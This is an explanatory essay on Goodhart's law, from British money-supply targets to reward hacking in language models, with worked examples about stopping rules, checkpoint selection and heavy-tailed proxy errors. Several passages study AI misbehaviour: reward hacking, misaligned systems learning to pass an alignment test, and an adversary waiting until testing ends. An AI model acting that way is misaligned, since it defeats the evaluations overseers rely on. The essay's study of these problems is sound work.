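# Whether Goodhart's law can be detected in time: choosing when to stop optimising a proxy

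## Proxies, true objectives and how optimisation separates them

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure which tracks something people care about tends to stop tracking it once they make the measure a target. It is named after Charles Goodhart, a British economist who advised the Bank of England in the 1970s. People now apply the law to exam results, hospital targets and the training of artificial intelligence. One common response is to optimise the measure for a while, then stop before the damage starts. People then have to choose when to stop, usually while the measure is still improving and what they actually want is hard or impossible to observe.

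### What Goodhart observed

In 1970 Goodhart and a colleague, Andrew Crockett, published estimates of how much money people and firms in Britain would hold, given incomes, prices and interest rates. Relationships of this kind looked fairly stable, and they mattered to central banks, which hoped to steer inflation through the quantity of money. In 1971 the Bank of England dropped its ceilings on bank lending, and the big banks gave up the agreement that had fixed their interest rates.

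Three years later Hacche, a Bank of England economist, tested the old relationships against the new period in *The demand for money in the United Kingdom*. Hacche fitted equations to data from late 1963 to the third quarter of 1971 and used them to forecast the next ten quarters. For M3, a broad measure of money that includes interest-bearing deposits, the forecast was too low in nine quarters out of ten, and in eight of those the error was more than twice the equation's standard error. For M1, a narrower measure, only two errors were that large.

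Goodhart (2014), in *Competition and Credit Control*, explains that banks competing for deposits raised the rates they paid to savers while holding down the rates they charged borrowers. At times a firm could earn more on a deposit than it paid on a loan, so firms borrowed money to deposit it. M3 grew at an annual rate of almost 30 per cent during one half of 1973, and Goodhart judged much of this growth artificial, with little meaning for the real economy.

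Goodhart discussed these problems at a conference in Sydney in 1975, in a paper he later reprinted as *Problems of Monetary Management* (1984). He remarked that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" when someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes". In *Goodhart's law* (2018), he described the remark as a humorous, throwaway line based on limited observation. He had noticed that in most countries the breakdown seemed worst for whichever measure of money the authorities had chosen as their target.

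*The long road to 1981*, a history of British money supply targets, dates the government's serious interest in them to 1975 and after, when the M3 equation had already failed. Between 1971 and 1974 officials watched M3 as an index, and the reform of banking probably did more to change its meaning than any attempt to hit a target.

Writers soon reworded Goodhart's law. The Spectator's *Lawgiver returns* (1986) credited Goodhart with the idea that a statistic is accurate when people use it for observation and inaccurate when they use it for control. The best-known version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure," comes from *'Improving ratings'*, a paper by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern (1997) about the auditing of British universities.

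Goodhart described a relationship between two quantities, where the authorities push on one in the hope of moving the other. Strathern's sentence mentions only one quantity, so read literally it implies that no target can be a good measure. Dan Davies, in *goodhart as epistemologist*, offers two counterexamples. A thermostat both measures and targets the temperature of a room, and temperature remains a good measure of what the thermostat controls. A campaign to eradicate smallpox can measure its progress by counting smallpox infections. The problem Goodhart described arises only when what someone measures differs from what they want. Neither wording specifies how much pressure the relationship can bear before it fails.

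### Proxy, true objective, pressure, turning point

Suppose a school wants its pupils to understand mathematics, and judges its teaching by their exam marks. Understanding is the *true objective*, which is what the school actually wants, and the exam mark is the *proxy*, the measurable quantity it optimises instead. *Optimisation pressure* is how hard the school pushes on the proxy, which might be measured here by the number of lessons it devotes to raising marks. The first of those lessons go to topics that pupils have not grasped, so marks and understanding rise together. Later lessons go to past papers and tricks for recognising question types. Marks keep rising, but understanding levels off and eventually suffers, because the drilling replaces lessons that would have taught pupils something. The *turning point* is the amount of pressure beyond which adding more lowers the true objective.

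Optimising a proxy can still improve the true objective after a gap has opened between them. If drilling raises a school's marks by ten points and a fair test of understanding would show a gain of four, the marks overstate the improvement, but the pupils are still better off than before. The turning point comes only when the next lesson of drilling leaves them knowing less.

Optimisation pressure is easier to measure in machine learning. The proxy is often a reward model, a program trained on human judgements to score a language model's answers. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) describes the simplest way of optimising against such a score, called *best-of-n*. This method draws n answers to the same question from the language model, scores each one with the proxy, and returns the answer with the highest score. There is no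 optimisation when n = 1. A larger n widens the search and increases the pressure.

Other methods retrain the model, so they have no n to count. To put them on the same scale, researchers use the *KL divergence*, which measures how far optimisation has moved the distribution of answers from the one the model started with. They divide each answer's probability after optimisation by its probability before, take the logarithm of that ratio, and average the result over the answers the optimised system gives. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. A value of zero means the distribution has not changed.

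For best-of-n, *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) uses the conventional formula for KL divergence, log n − (n − 1)/n. If all possible answers are ranked by proxy score, from 0 at the bottom to 1 at the top, choosing the best of n multiplies the probability of an answer at rank u by n·uⁿ⁻¹, so an answer at the very top becomes n times as likely. Averaging the logarithm of that factor over the chosen answers gives the formula. The divergence is about 1.4 nats for ten draws, 3.6 for a hundred and 5.9 for a thousand. Each tenfold increase in draws adds only a little over two nats, so even a search with a huge number of draws can have a modest KL divergence.

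### Four ways for the proxy to fail

*Goodhart Taxonomy* (Garrabrant, 2017) distinguished four mechanisms by which a proxy and the true objective separate. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) defined them more exactly and divided some of them further. The differences matter for catching the damage in time because the mechanisms leave different traces.

In **regressional** Goodhart, the proxy is the true objective plus some error, as it usually is, so selecting for a high proxy also selects for a high error. Height helps in basketball, but a random seven-footer will probably play worse than the best player, who may be much shorter. The gap between score and quality grows gradually and predictably. If quality and error are independent, follow bell curves and vary equally, an option that scores four points above average will on average be two points better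 in quality. Under those conditions the option with the highest score is still the best bet, so selecting for higher scores widens the gap but never lowers expected quality. This is also the easiest failure to see. Garrabrant recommends optimising one measure and estimating the true value from a second whose errors are independent of the first's, as machine-learning researchers do when they hold back some of their data for testing.

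**Causal** failure can occur when the proxy and the objective move together but the proxy does not cause the objective. Basketball players are tall, for example, but taking up basketball does not make a person taller. The failure comes from the optimiser's intervention and often shows on the first attempt, because the proxy moves and the objective does not. A small trial can expose it if somebody measures the objective. The failure can also build up slowly. In Manheim and Garrabrant's example, a developer places windmills according to a map of wind speeds and eventually builds so many that they change the wind. Causal failure of this sort requires an intervention, so it does not arise in best-of-n, which picks among answers without altering them.

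**Extremal.** A relationship that holds over the ordinary range may fail at the extremes. Robert Wadlow, the tallest man on record at 8 feet 11 inches, needed leg braces to walk. The damage can be sudden. Manheim and Garrabrant describe a wind gauge that reads too low above the speed it was designed for, a fault that data from calmer days would never reveal. In other cases, the true relationship is the same everywhere, but the optimiser has only a rough approximation of it, and the error grows as the search moves away from the ordinary range.

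Garrabrant also gives an abstract case that shows how an extremal failure can produce a turning point. Options are plotted by their proxy and true objective values, which are positively correlated, but only the options inside a certain circle are possible. The option with the highest proxy value out of a few draws will probably be good on both measures. Out of an extremely large number of draws, it will lie at the edge of the circle where the proxy is greatest, and there the true objective is only average. As the search widens, the true value of the selected option therefore rises and then falls back to average. Options near that edge are so rare that a correlation computed from ordinary options would hardly reflect them.

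**Adversarial.** Somebody else may have an interest in breaking the link between the proxy and the objective. If scouts select on height, aspiring players can lie about their height. Manheim and Garrabrant place this mechanism closest to Campbell's law, a similar warning about social indicators. An adversary does the damage deliberately and chooses when to do it. *Robust Delegation*, an essay by Abram Demski and Garrabrant for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), points out that a capable adversary would not begin to manipulate the proxy until the testing was over. A clean test is then weak evidence that the proxy can be trusted, and the usual remedy of testing for longer may only teach the adversary to wait.

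Garrabrant considers the adversarial mechanism the main one behind Goodhart's original law, but the British record fits that account loosely at best. The firms that borrowed in order to deposit were exploiting a difference between two interest rates, and would have done so whether or not anyone was watching M3. The episode seems better described as a change of regime that the authorities themselves caused.

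Demski and Garrabrant add that the mechanisms tend to appear in a rough order as optimisation pressure increases: regressional, causal, extremal, then adversarial. They give no data for this ordering. If it is even roughly right, a low-pressure trial that shows no problems is decent evidence about the regressional and causal mechanisms but little evidence about the extremal and adversarial ones.

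### The usual picture, and three questions about it

An experimenter can see a proxy and a true objective separate only if the true objective is known, and in practice it is not. Researchers therefore use a *gold reward*, a score treated as the true objective for the length of the experiment. Aouad and colleagues used a reward model with 70 billion parameters in place of human judgement, and trained proxy models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on its preferences.

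The best-known result from this kind of set-up comes from Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton (2023). As Aouad and colleagues summarise it, the gold reward at first rises roughly with the square root of the KL divergence, then falls beyond a certain divergence. If the square-root relationship held exactly, doubling the gain from best-of-10 would take four times the divergence, or about 740 draws. The proxy score keeps rising even after the gold reward starts to fall. Khalaf and colleagues call the gold reward's turning point the hacking threshold, after *reward hacking*, the machine-learning term for a system that scores highly on its reward without doing the intended task.

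The effect has been compared to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's value. The comparison explains why the chosen answer's proxy score overstates its quality, but it does not by itself explain why quality would fall with more searching. Considering more answers shifts the choice towards those with higher proxy scores. If higher-scoring answers were better on average all the way up the scale, this could only help, however much the scores overstated quality. The true objective falls only if answers at the top of the proxy's range are worse, on average, than answers some way below them. Whether they are is an empirical question, and the fall does not always occur.

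Deciding when to stop involves three questions. The first is whether there is a turning point within the range of pressure anyone intends to apply. The answer depends on how the proxy relates to the objective at the extremes, and someone who understands the mechanism can sometimes answer this before optimisation begins. The second is where the turning point lies, if there is one. Locating it requires some measurements of the true objective or a trustworthy limit on the proxy's error. The third is what would show that optimisation has passed it. A rising proxy cannot show this, because under Khalaf and colleagues' definition the proxy keeps rising on both sides of the threshold.

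Someone can answer one of these without being able to answer the others. In February 1971, before the Bank published its reform, Goodhart advised his colleagues that the change would make M3 misleading and that they should concentrate on M1. He foresaw that the proxy would fail, though not by how much, and the Bank did not switch. By the last quarter of that year, M3 already exceeded the forecast from Hacche's equation by more than twice the standard error, while M1 was close to its forecast. The M3 figures alone showed only that the money stock was growing fast. Detecting that the old relationship had broken down required comparing those figures with a forecast based on it.

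## Why knowing that one should stop does not say which metric to stop on

Suppose the school that judges its teaching by exam marks steps up its drilling over a year, and the average mark at four successive readings is 50, 60, 70 and 80. Two different worlds could produce those marks. In the benign world, drilling teaches pupils less than the marks suggest but does them no harm. In the harmful world, drilling begins to crowd out real teaching after the second reading.

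| Reading | Exam mark, both worlds | Understanding, benign world | Understanding, harmful world |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 2 | 60 | 58 | 58 |
| 3 | 70 | 65 | 55 |
| 4 | 80 | 70 | 45 |

The school should carry on to the fourth reading in the benign world and stop at the second in the harmful one. Its marks are identical in both, so any rule that uses only the marks will stop at the same reading in both, no matter how elaborate the rule is or how accurately the papers are marked.

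Knowing Goodhart's law does not help the head teacher much either, because the law implies only that the harmful world is possible, and the decision depends on how probable that world is. If the benign world has probability p, expected understanding is 58 for a school that stops at the second reading, 55 + 10p at the third and 45 + 25p at the fourth. The best place to stop is the second reading if p is below 0.3, the third if p is between 0.3 and two thirds, and the fourth if p is higher. The marks are equally likely in both worlds, so a head who starts with p = 0.5 still has p = 0.5 after seeing all four. That head would stop at the third reading, where expected understanding is 60.

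To do better, the school needs a measurement that differs between the two worlds. Even a perfect test of understanding would show the difference only at the third reading, when pupils in the harmful world have already lost three points. If the two worlds are equally likely, a school with such a test would average 62.5. Machine-learning engineers can go back to an earlier point because they save copies of a model, called checkpoints, during training. Someone who could return to the second reading after seeing the third would average 64.

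Engineers who train language models have the same problem with a rising reward. Bajaj (2026) points out in *Evaluation Blindness* that the KL divergence, which they usually watch as well, gives no warning either, because it stays inside the limit they set. The damage shows only in a separate evaluation, which teams often skip or leave until the end. Bajaj calls such blindness structural when no function of the available signals could separate a failing system from a healthy one, and incidental when a suitable measurement exists but nobody has put it in place. A school that has only exam marks is structurally blind, however it analyses them.

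An extra measurement can also miss the damage. A study that Bajaj cites recorded a system whose accuracy stayed between 0.86 and 0.88 over five evaluation periods while the diversity of its outputs fell by a factor of 6.5. Anyone using accuracy as the check would have seen nothing wrong. Choosing a useful check requires some idea of what is likely to go wrong.

### The second metric is a proxy too

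Suppose the school has interviewers ask pupils to explain how they solved a problem. In the harmful world, the interview scores might be 50, 57, 54 and 46, and the head would stop the drilling. But interview scores are also only a proxy for understanding. Articulate pupils do better than shy ones, and teachers who hear about the interviews may start drilling explanations. Before relying on the interviews, the head needs to know whether the scores will keep tracking understanding as the drilling increases, which is the same question the head had about exam marks. Answering it takes a third measure, and the same question applies to that measure too.

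*nostalgebraist: Recursive Goodhart's Law* (Kaj_Sotala, 2020) quotes a version of this argument by the blogger nostalgebraist on the forum LessWrong. Nostalgebraist found it hard to explain to a sceptic why falling foul of Goodhart's law is bad. Anyone explaining this must at some point claim that the results are worse, which requires a standard for judging them. Nostalgebraist wrote that this standard, on a close look, "has Goodhart problems of its own". A formal example can settle the argument, but only by assuming that some function gives the one true target. The table above makes this assumption by including two columns headed "understanding", which no real school has.

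One commenter, Brendan Long, objected that a goal can be well defined and still be impossible to measure. Someone who gives to a COVID-19 charity wants fewer people to catch the disease, by acceptable means. That goal is clear, but if the donor chooses a charity by its effect on official case numbers, the charity could bribe people not to report cases. Kaj_Sotala replied that fewer cases is probably itself a proxy for something like preventing deaths or helping society, and that following this chain back far enough leads to something ill defined.

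Abram Demski suggested in reply that someone who writes down a "true goal" next to a "proxy" has probably written down two proxies of differing quality. This is compatible with Long's objection. The two-worlds example depends only on there being a fact about how much the pupils understand, and there may well be one. A stopping rule, however, has to refer to something people can write down and observe, and Demski seems right about goals of that kind.

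Choosing a metric is harder when the goal itself is unsettled. David Manheim imagined a child in a sweet shop who has one dollar and wants everything. No metric for choosing sweets will make the child happy, because the child's wishes conflict. Manheim would call this a failure to decide what one wants, not a Goodhart problem, but it still affects the choice of when to stop. Suppose drilling raises pupils' confidence up to the third reading, while their understanding peaks at the second. Two governors who weigh confidence and understanding differently will put the turning point in different places, and better measurement will not settle their disagreement.

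Dagon, another commenter in Kaj_Sotala's thread, was less worried, and thought that people can usually work out the range within which a measurement is good enough, except perhaps in theoretical work on AI. In Dagon's experience, people readily accept that a metric may go wrong, and the hard part is "figuring out checksum metrics or triggers to re-evaluate the control inputs". A checksum is a short number calculated from a file. If the number changes, the file has changed, but nobody could reconstruct the file from the number. A checking measure could likewise show that something has gone wrong without capturing everything the school wants.

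### Whether a better proxy would solve the problem

Perhaps the school needs a better proxy. Sven Neth examines this possibility in *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026), using a model by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell. In this model, the true objective depends on many features of the world, the proxy counts only some of them, and resources are limited. Maximising the proxy drives every omitted feature to its lowest possible level, because moving resources from an omitted feature to a counted one raises the proxy.

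In Neth's example, the true objective is happiness h plus beauty b, resources allow any combination for which 2ʰ + 2ᵇ is at most 20, and the proxy counts only happiness. Someone who starts with 3 of each, for a total of 6, and maximises the proxy ends with about 4.25 of happiness and no beauty. Someone who starts with 2 of each, for a total of 4, ends at the same place, slightly better off than before. But even this second person would do better to stop early. They have enough spare resources to raise happiness to 4 before beauty has to fall, for a total of 6, and any further gain in happiness reduces beauty by a larger amount.

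Neth proves that fully optimising a proxy leaves things worse than at the start under a fairly mild condition. The world must start with some of a feature the proxy omits, and losing all of that feature must make things worse overall, whatever else improves. The theorem still applies to a more complete proxy if it omits one such feature. But it only describes the long-run result of full optimisation, and Neth accepts that using a proxy may be fine if nobody optimises it too hard. In the example, even a proxy that ignores half of what matters can do a lot of good for someone who knows when to stop.

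One remedy Neth considers is "chill optimization", optimising the best available proxy and stopping when the true objective starts to fall. This requires people to know only whether things are getting better or worse, which is much less demanding than a full measure of value. Neth warns that even the direction can be hard to judge, since effects may arrive late and a fall may have an unrelated cause, such as a natural disaster. Neth's condition also weakens Manheim's worry somewhat, because it requires only a ranking of states from worse to better, and the ranking may have gaps.

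### Why not optimise the checking measure?

Even if the interviews are good enough to tell the school when to stop, optimising interview scores instead of exam marks is often too expensive. A training run that scores a thousand answers at each of a thousand steps needs a million scores. People could not supply that many at a reasonable price, but they could grade 200 answers at each of 20 checkpoints, which is 4,000 in all. Slow measures are also hard to optimise directly. A result that takes six months to arrive can show whether last year's policy worked, but it comes too late to guide weekly lessons.

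Even when the measure is quick and easy to use, checking a system with it is different from optimising the system to score well on it. *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different*, a post on the Alignment Forum, gives an example. A developer has a list of ideas for training an AI system, and nine in ten would produce a misaligned system, one with aims its developer did not intend. The developer has a test that 90 per cent of aligned systems pass and 90 per cent of misaligned ones fail, but a small change to a failing system is enough to make it pass.

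If the developer rewards the system during training for passing the test, a misaligned system will probably just learn to pass, and the chance that the finished system is aligned stays at about 10 per cent. The developer could instead keep the test until training is over, discard any system that fails, and try another idea from the list. Out of 100 such systems, 9 of the 10 aligned ones would pass, and so would 9 of the 90 misaligned ones. A system that passes therefore has a 50 per cent chance of being aligned. The post compares this to looking for a French speaker by asking strangers in the street to translate a sentence. That works well enough unless a poster around the corner has announced the sentence and a prize, because then anyone can look up the translation.

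Only 18 systems in 100 pass, so the developer should expect to train five or six before one does. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a reply to the post, supposes that a run costs $10 billion and that an organisation will discard only a few. It adds that successive attempts are not independent, because they come from the same community and often the same people, so each failure is a reason to expect the next attempt to fail.

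The reply also denies that holding the test back is always better. The odds that a passing system is aligned equal the odds before the test, multiplied by how many times more likely an aligned system is to pass than a misaligned one. Training on the test may make a pass less informative but still raise the odds before the test, for instance by steering the system towards good behaviour early on. In the worked example, if training on the test made it useless, that training would have to raise the share of aligned systems from 10 per cent to more than 50 to be better than holding the test back. That is a lot to expect from a test that systems can pass so easily, though a better test might achieve it.

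### Choosing among twenty checkpoints

A team that picks a stopping point usually keeps the checkpoint with the best score instead of the first one that passes, which puts some optimisation pressure on the checking measure. Suppose graders score 20 checkpoints from one training run, and each score is the checkpoint's true quality plus an independent, normally distributed error with mean zero and the same standard deviation. The winner's error cannot be larger than the largest of the 20 errors, which averages 1.87 standard deviations, so the winning score overstates the winner's quality by at most about that much on average.

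The overstatement is usually smaller than that. Smith and Winkler named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006) and calculated its size for three options in *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007). On average, the winner's score is too high by 0.85 standard deviations when all three are equally good, 0.54 when their true values are one standard deviation apart, and 0.07 when they are three standard deviations apart. (The 2006 paper gave the second figure as 0.22 because of a mistake in its simulation.) The further apart the options are, the more the winner's place depends on quality rather than luck. With 20 checkpoints, the overstatement reaches the full 1.9 standard deviations only when they are all equally good, in which case it does not matter which one the team keeps.

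The team's expected loss from choosing the wrong checkpoint is also at most 1.9 standard deviations of the error. The winner scored at least as high as the best checkpoint, so if it is actually worse by some amount, its error must exceed the best checkpoint's error by at least that amount. The best checkpoint's error is zero on average, so the expected loss is no larger than the winner's expected error. If the graders put 400 fresh questions to each checkpoint and the model answers about 70 per cent correctly, the standard deviation is about 2.3 percentage points and the expected loss is at most about 4.3 points. By comparison, the school that carried on to the last reading in the harmful world lost 13 points.

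Choosing the best of 20 checkpoints puts about 2.0 nats of pressure, measured by KL divergence, on the checking measure. This answers the objection well if the errors are random. But if the graders like long answers and training makes the answers longer, their error grows as training goes on. Their scores might then still be rising after quality has started to fall, and the best of the 20 would be the last. Using fewer checkpoints would not fix this, because the check has the same flaw as the proxy.

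### How pressure builds up again

Teams rarely train a model only once. Twenty runs with 20 checkpoints each give 400 candidates, and a hundred runs give 2,000. By a formula in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* (Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues, 2024), the largest of 400 independent normal errors averages 2.97 standard deviations, and the largest of 2,000 averages 3.44. The average for a hundred runs is therefore less than double the 1.87 for a single run. If repeated use had no other effect, a team could keep using the same check for years.

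Redesigns are more dangerous because each one builds on the last, so the team begins to optimise the check, whether or not it means to. Suppose a team tries 20 variants of a model, keeps the one the graders like best, makes 20 variants of that, and continues for ten rounds. All the variants have the same true quality, but each has a new quirk that graders overrate or underrate and that its descendants inherit. The winner of each round adds 1.87 standard deviations of error on average, so after ten rounds the score is too high by 18.7. A single choice among 200 unrelated variants would take the graders the same amount of work but produce an error of about 2.7.

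*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found this kind of pressure on Chatbot Arena, where users compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. Some companies could test many versions privately and publish only the best result. Meta had 27 private versions on the site in the month before it released Llama 4. The researchers, several of them at Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard, submitted two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Each score had a margin of about 20 points either way. If those are 95 per cent intervals, chance alone would put two identical models about 12 points apart on average, so a 17-point gap is unremarkable, but a company could still gain from it by publishing only the higher score.

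LMArena, which runs the site, disputes how much this matters in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It estimates the boost at around 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, and expects it to shrink to zero as new votes come in. New votes will indeed remove the part of a winner's score that was luck. But Singh and colleagues also trained models on different amounts of Arena data. Raising the share of Arena data from none to 70 per cent increased the win rate from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent on a test set that closely tracks the Arena, with little benefit on other tasks. Those models had learned what suits this kind of test, and more votes from the same users would not correct for that.

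How far this happens in ordinary use is less clear. Theory predicts that researchers who keep reusing one test set will eventually fit their models to its peculiarities, as *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) notes. Yet thousands of papers have used the image-recognition benchmark ImageNet, and when researchers tested the models on newly collected images, they ranked in nearly the same order. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) describes this as a surprise and reports a similar result for Kaggle competitions, where many thousands of teams may work on one problem. Accuracy did drop on the new ImageNet images, according to *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026), but improvements on the old images mostly carried over. This is encouraging for choosing a checkpoint, which depends on the order of the scores and not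 on their exact values. However, neighbouring checkpoints probably differ much less than ImageNet models do, so a smaller error could change their order.

The evidence from automated search is less reassuring. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) tested AI agents that modify themselves and keep the changes that score better on a benchmark. One framework wrongly accepted 71 changes even when the benchmark had 10,000 items. Another, using 2,000 items, was so cautious that it accepted only 1.3 changes per run and gained 2.35 percentage points, while a statistical method for reusing the benchmark safely gained 7.02. In *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (2026), simulated attackers who could see which submissions did well on particular tasks inflated their scores more than attackers who saw only new overall records. Counting runs therefore underestimates how heavily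 a team is optimising against its checking measure if the team studies a detailed breakdown of that measure after every run.

### What the regress proves

The regress proves that nobody can establish a metric's soundness by looking at that metric alone. This holds for interviews as well as exam marks, but it does not prove that the two are equally bad. To prefer interviews as a check, the school needs only a good reason to think that drilling distorts them less.

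One way to get such a reason is to plant a fault and see whether the check finds it. *Calibrating alignment evals* proposes training AI models to misbehave in known ways and counting how many an evaluation catches. The count affects how people should interpret the evaluation's results. Suppose an evaluation never fails a sound system and passes 97 per cent of a batch. If it catches 99 per cent of faulty systems, about 3 per cent of the batch is faulty, but if it catches only 60 per cent, 5 per cent is faulty. The school could similarly interview a class that it knows has spent a term on nothing but past papers. If those pupils have high marks but do poorly in the interviews, the interviews can detect at least this kind of damage, though they may still miss kinds that nobody thought to plant.

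Several imperfect checks can be better than one if they have different faults. In the example where a system that passed one test had a 50 per cent chance of being aligned, a system that also passed a second test of the same quality, with independent errors, would have a 90 per cent chance. Independent errors are hard to ensure because, as Neth points out, a whole set of proxies can leave out the same feature if nobody knows how to measure it.

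Some measures are also harder to game than others. A commenter in Kaj_Sotala's thread recalled confessing to a professor that he was passing his courses by studying old exam papers instead of the subject. The professor already knew that most students did this and did not mind. He said that only people intelligent enough to pass a good exam honestly could cheat on it. A school could prepare its pupils quite intensively for such an exam before their marks stopped reflecting their understanding.

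## Checking whether there is a turning point at all

In the benign world of the earlier example, a school that stopped drilling at the second reading would leave its pupils with an understanding of 58, when continuing would have raised it to 70. Stopping early forgoes further gains whenever the true objective is still rising. So it makes sense to check whether there is a turning point before trying to locate it, and the answer depends largely on the proxy's errors.

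### Two proxies, only one of which turns

In the simplest model, the one behind regressional Goodhart, an option's proxy score is its true value plus an independent error. If both are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, an option that scores m has an expected true value of m/2. The highest-scoring of ten options has an average score of 2.2 and an average true value of 1.1. For a thousand options, these averages are 4.6 and 2.3, and for a million they are 6.9 and 3.4. Expected true value keeps rising as more options are searched, so the only reason to stop is the resources the search uses.

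In the second example, all true values between 0 and 1 are equally common, and the error is always at least 0.1 and exceeds any larger amount x with probability (0.1/x)³. One error in eight is therefore above 0.2, and one in a thousand is above 1. This is a power law, a common kind of heavy-tailed distribution. In ordinary data the second proxy looks much better than the first, because its correlation with the true objective is 0.96, compared with 0.71 for the first. The table gives the average gain in the true objective, in standard deviations, from keeping only the options with the highest scores.

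| Options kept | Gain with normal errors | Gain with power-law errors |
|---|---|---|
| Top half | 0.56 | 0.85 |
| Top 10 per cent | 1.24 | 1.46 |
| Top 1 per cent | 1.88 | 1.20 |
| Top 0.1 per cent | 2.38 | 0.75 |
| Top 0.01 per cent | 2.80 | 0.39 |
| Top one in a million | 3.50 | 0.09 |

With power-law errors, the gain peaks when about the top 8 per cent are kept, then shrinks towards zero as selection gets stricter. Someone who compared the two proxies by keeping the top tenth would prefer the second, but it would be the worse choice for any much stricter selection.

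The difference comes from how much a high threshold favours good options over bad ones. To score at least 2, an option worth 1 needs an error of at least 1, while an option worth 0 needs an error of at least 2. Under the power law, the good option is eight times as likely to reach that score. To score at least 10, the two options need errors of at least 9 and 10, and the good one is only 1.4 times as likely to succeed, so passing the threshold is almost no evidence of quality. With a standard normal error, the good option is about 7 times as likely to score at least 2 and almost 15,000 times as likely to score at least 10.

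### Weak, strong and benign cases

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, classify such cases by the correlation between proxy and true objective among only the top-scoring options. Goodhart's law is *strong* if that correlation becomes negative, so that further optimisation does harm, as in the power-law example. It is *weak* if the correlation falls to about zero, so that further optimisation is useless. An exponentially distributed error gives the weak form, with a correlation of exactly zero at high proxy thresholds. If the error averages 0.1 and true values again lie between 0 and 1, the expected true value rises to 0.90 and stays there however high the threshold is set.

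The normal case is less worrying because the expected true value keeps rising, even as the correlation among the top options drifts very slowly towards zero. The correlation shrinks because the surviving options all have nearly the same score.

For heavy-tailed errors, El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest a rough limit on selection. If the overall correlation is ρ, the share of options kept should be at least √(1/ρ² − 1). With a correlation of 0.9, that means keeping at least about the top half, and keeping only the top 1 per cent would require a correlation of 0.99995. The rule is too cautious for the example above, where it gives 30 per cent and the peak is at 8 per cent. It is much further out in one of their own cases, where the true objective also follows a power law. The rule gives one option in 256, but the harm begins at about one in four million. A correlation computed from ordinary options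 is evidently not enough to determine how extreme ones behave.

Thomas and Kwa (2023), in *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, prove a more general result for independent errors. Under two conditions, the expected true value returns to what it was with no selection as the bar rises. First, the error must be subexponential, which roughly means that its tail is heavier than an exponential one and that when two such errors add up to something huge, one of them nearly always accounts for almost all of it. Second, the true objective must have a lighter tail than the error, by a factor that grows somewhat faster than the bar. Since moderate selection helps, the expected true value must peak at some intermediate bar.

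If the proxy's error has a lighter tail than an exponential distribution, as normal and bounded errors do, and the true objective has no upper limit, the expected true value eventually grows without limit as optimisation continues, though it may dip along the way. Heavy-tailed errors can also be harmless if the true objective has an even heavier tail. When a few options are vastly better than the rest and no error is comparably large, a very high score most likely belongs to one of those options.

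Thomas and Kwa show that under this model, selection never lowers the expected true value below its starting point if the error is independent of the true value. For any given error, being selected requires the true value to exceed some threshold, which cannot lower the average. One reader objected to the word "catastrophic" because ending where one began is not a disaster. The reply was that the word alludes to "catastrophic forgetting" in machine learning, and that a developer whose alignment training left a model no better than before would have a serious problem.

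*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) extended the analysis to language models trained with a KL penalty, which deducts reward for moving away from the starting distribution. If the proxy's errors are light-tailed, loosening the penalty lets the true objective rise arbitrarily high, but if they are heavy-tailed, the penalty does not ensure that the true objective improves.

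### Errors that depend on the option

Independence is the weakest of these assumptions. A reviewer of Thomas and Kwa's post gave the example of smiles, which normally indicate happy people but would indicate nothing in a world full of artificial smiling faces. This kind of error appears only in particular kinds of world, so it is not random noise added to happiness. Thomas and Kwa agree, and expect complicated plans to have both larger effects and larger evaluation errors, although some very good options, such as formal proofs, may be unusually easy to check.

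Dependence between the true objective and the error is not enough to create a turning point. If the two are jointly normal, meaning that every weighted sum of them follows a bell curve, the expected true value is the proxy score times a constant, which is the covariance of proxy and objective divided by the variance of the proxy. The constant may be negative. For example, if the objective has a standard deviation of 1, and the error has a standard deviation of 2 and a correlation of −0.6 with the objective, each extra point of proxy lowers the expected true value by about 0.08 points. Because the relationship is a straight line, optimising the proxy either helps at every level of pressure or harms at every level, and a small trial would show which.

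Other kinds of dependence do much worse. Thomas and Kwa give an example in which the proxy is unbiased, yet selecting strictly on it lowers the expected true value. True values average 0 and follow an exponential curve in both directions. The proxy is exactly right about every good option. For a bad option worth −v, a coin toss decides whether it scores v² or the same distance on the other side of its true value, so an option worth −3 scores either 9 or −15. Keeping only options that score at least 1 raises the expected true value to 0.67, but a threshold of 4 lowers it to −1.3, and a threshold of 9 lowers it to −3.9. Only about one option in 16,000 scores 9 or more because it is worth that much, whereas one in 80 does so because it is worth −3 or less and gets the higher score. El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that the same thing can happen even when the error has the same variance at every true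 value, so establishing both the average error and its spread would not rule it out.

Making the errors smaller can also backfire. If both parts are normal and independent, and the error has a standard deviation of 2, the true value grows without limit as selection hardens. A comment on Thomas and Kwa's post considers removing the error from every option more than one standard deviation from average. The highest scores then come mostly from mediocre options with large errors, and the expected true value can get no further than 1. (The comment puts the limit at 0, but it works out at 1.)

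El-Mhamdi and Hoang think that feedback between a system and its surroundings is a likely source of such errors. They simulated a recommender system that adjusts its suggestions at a user's request, while the user's taste drifts towards whatever the system has already shown. The measure used to choose among 100,000 versions of the system gave the user's original taste ten times its proper weight, so it underestimated the drift. It still correlated at 0.8 with the user's real satisfaction. The version that scored highest on the measure, at 61,099, had a real satisfaction of 986, while the best version had 56,539.

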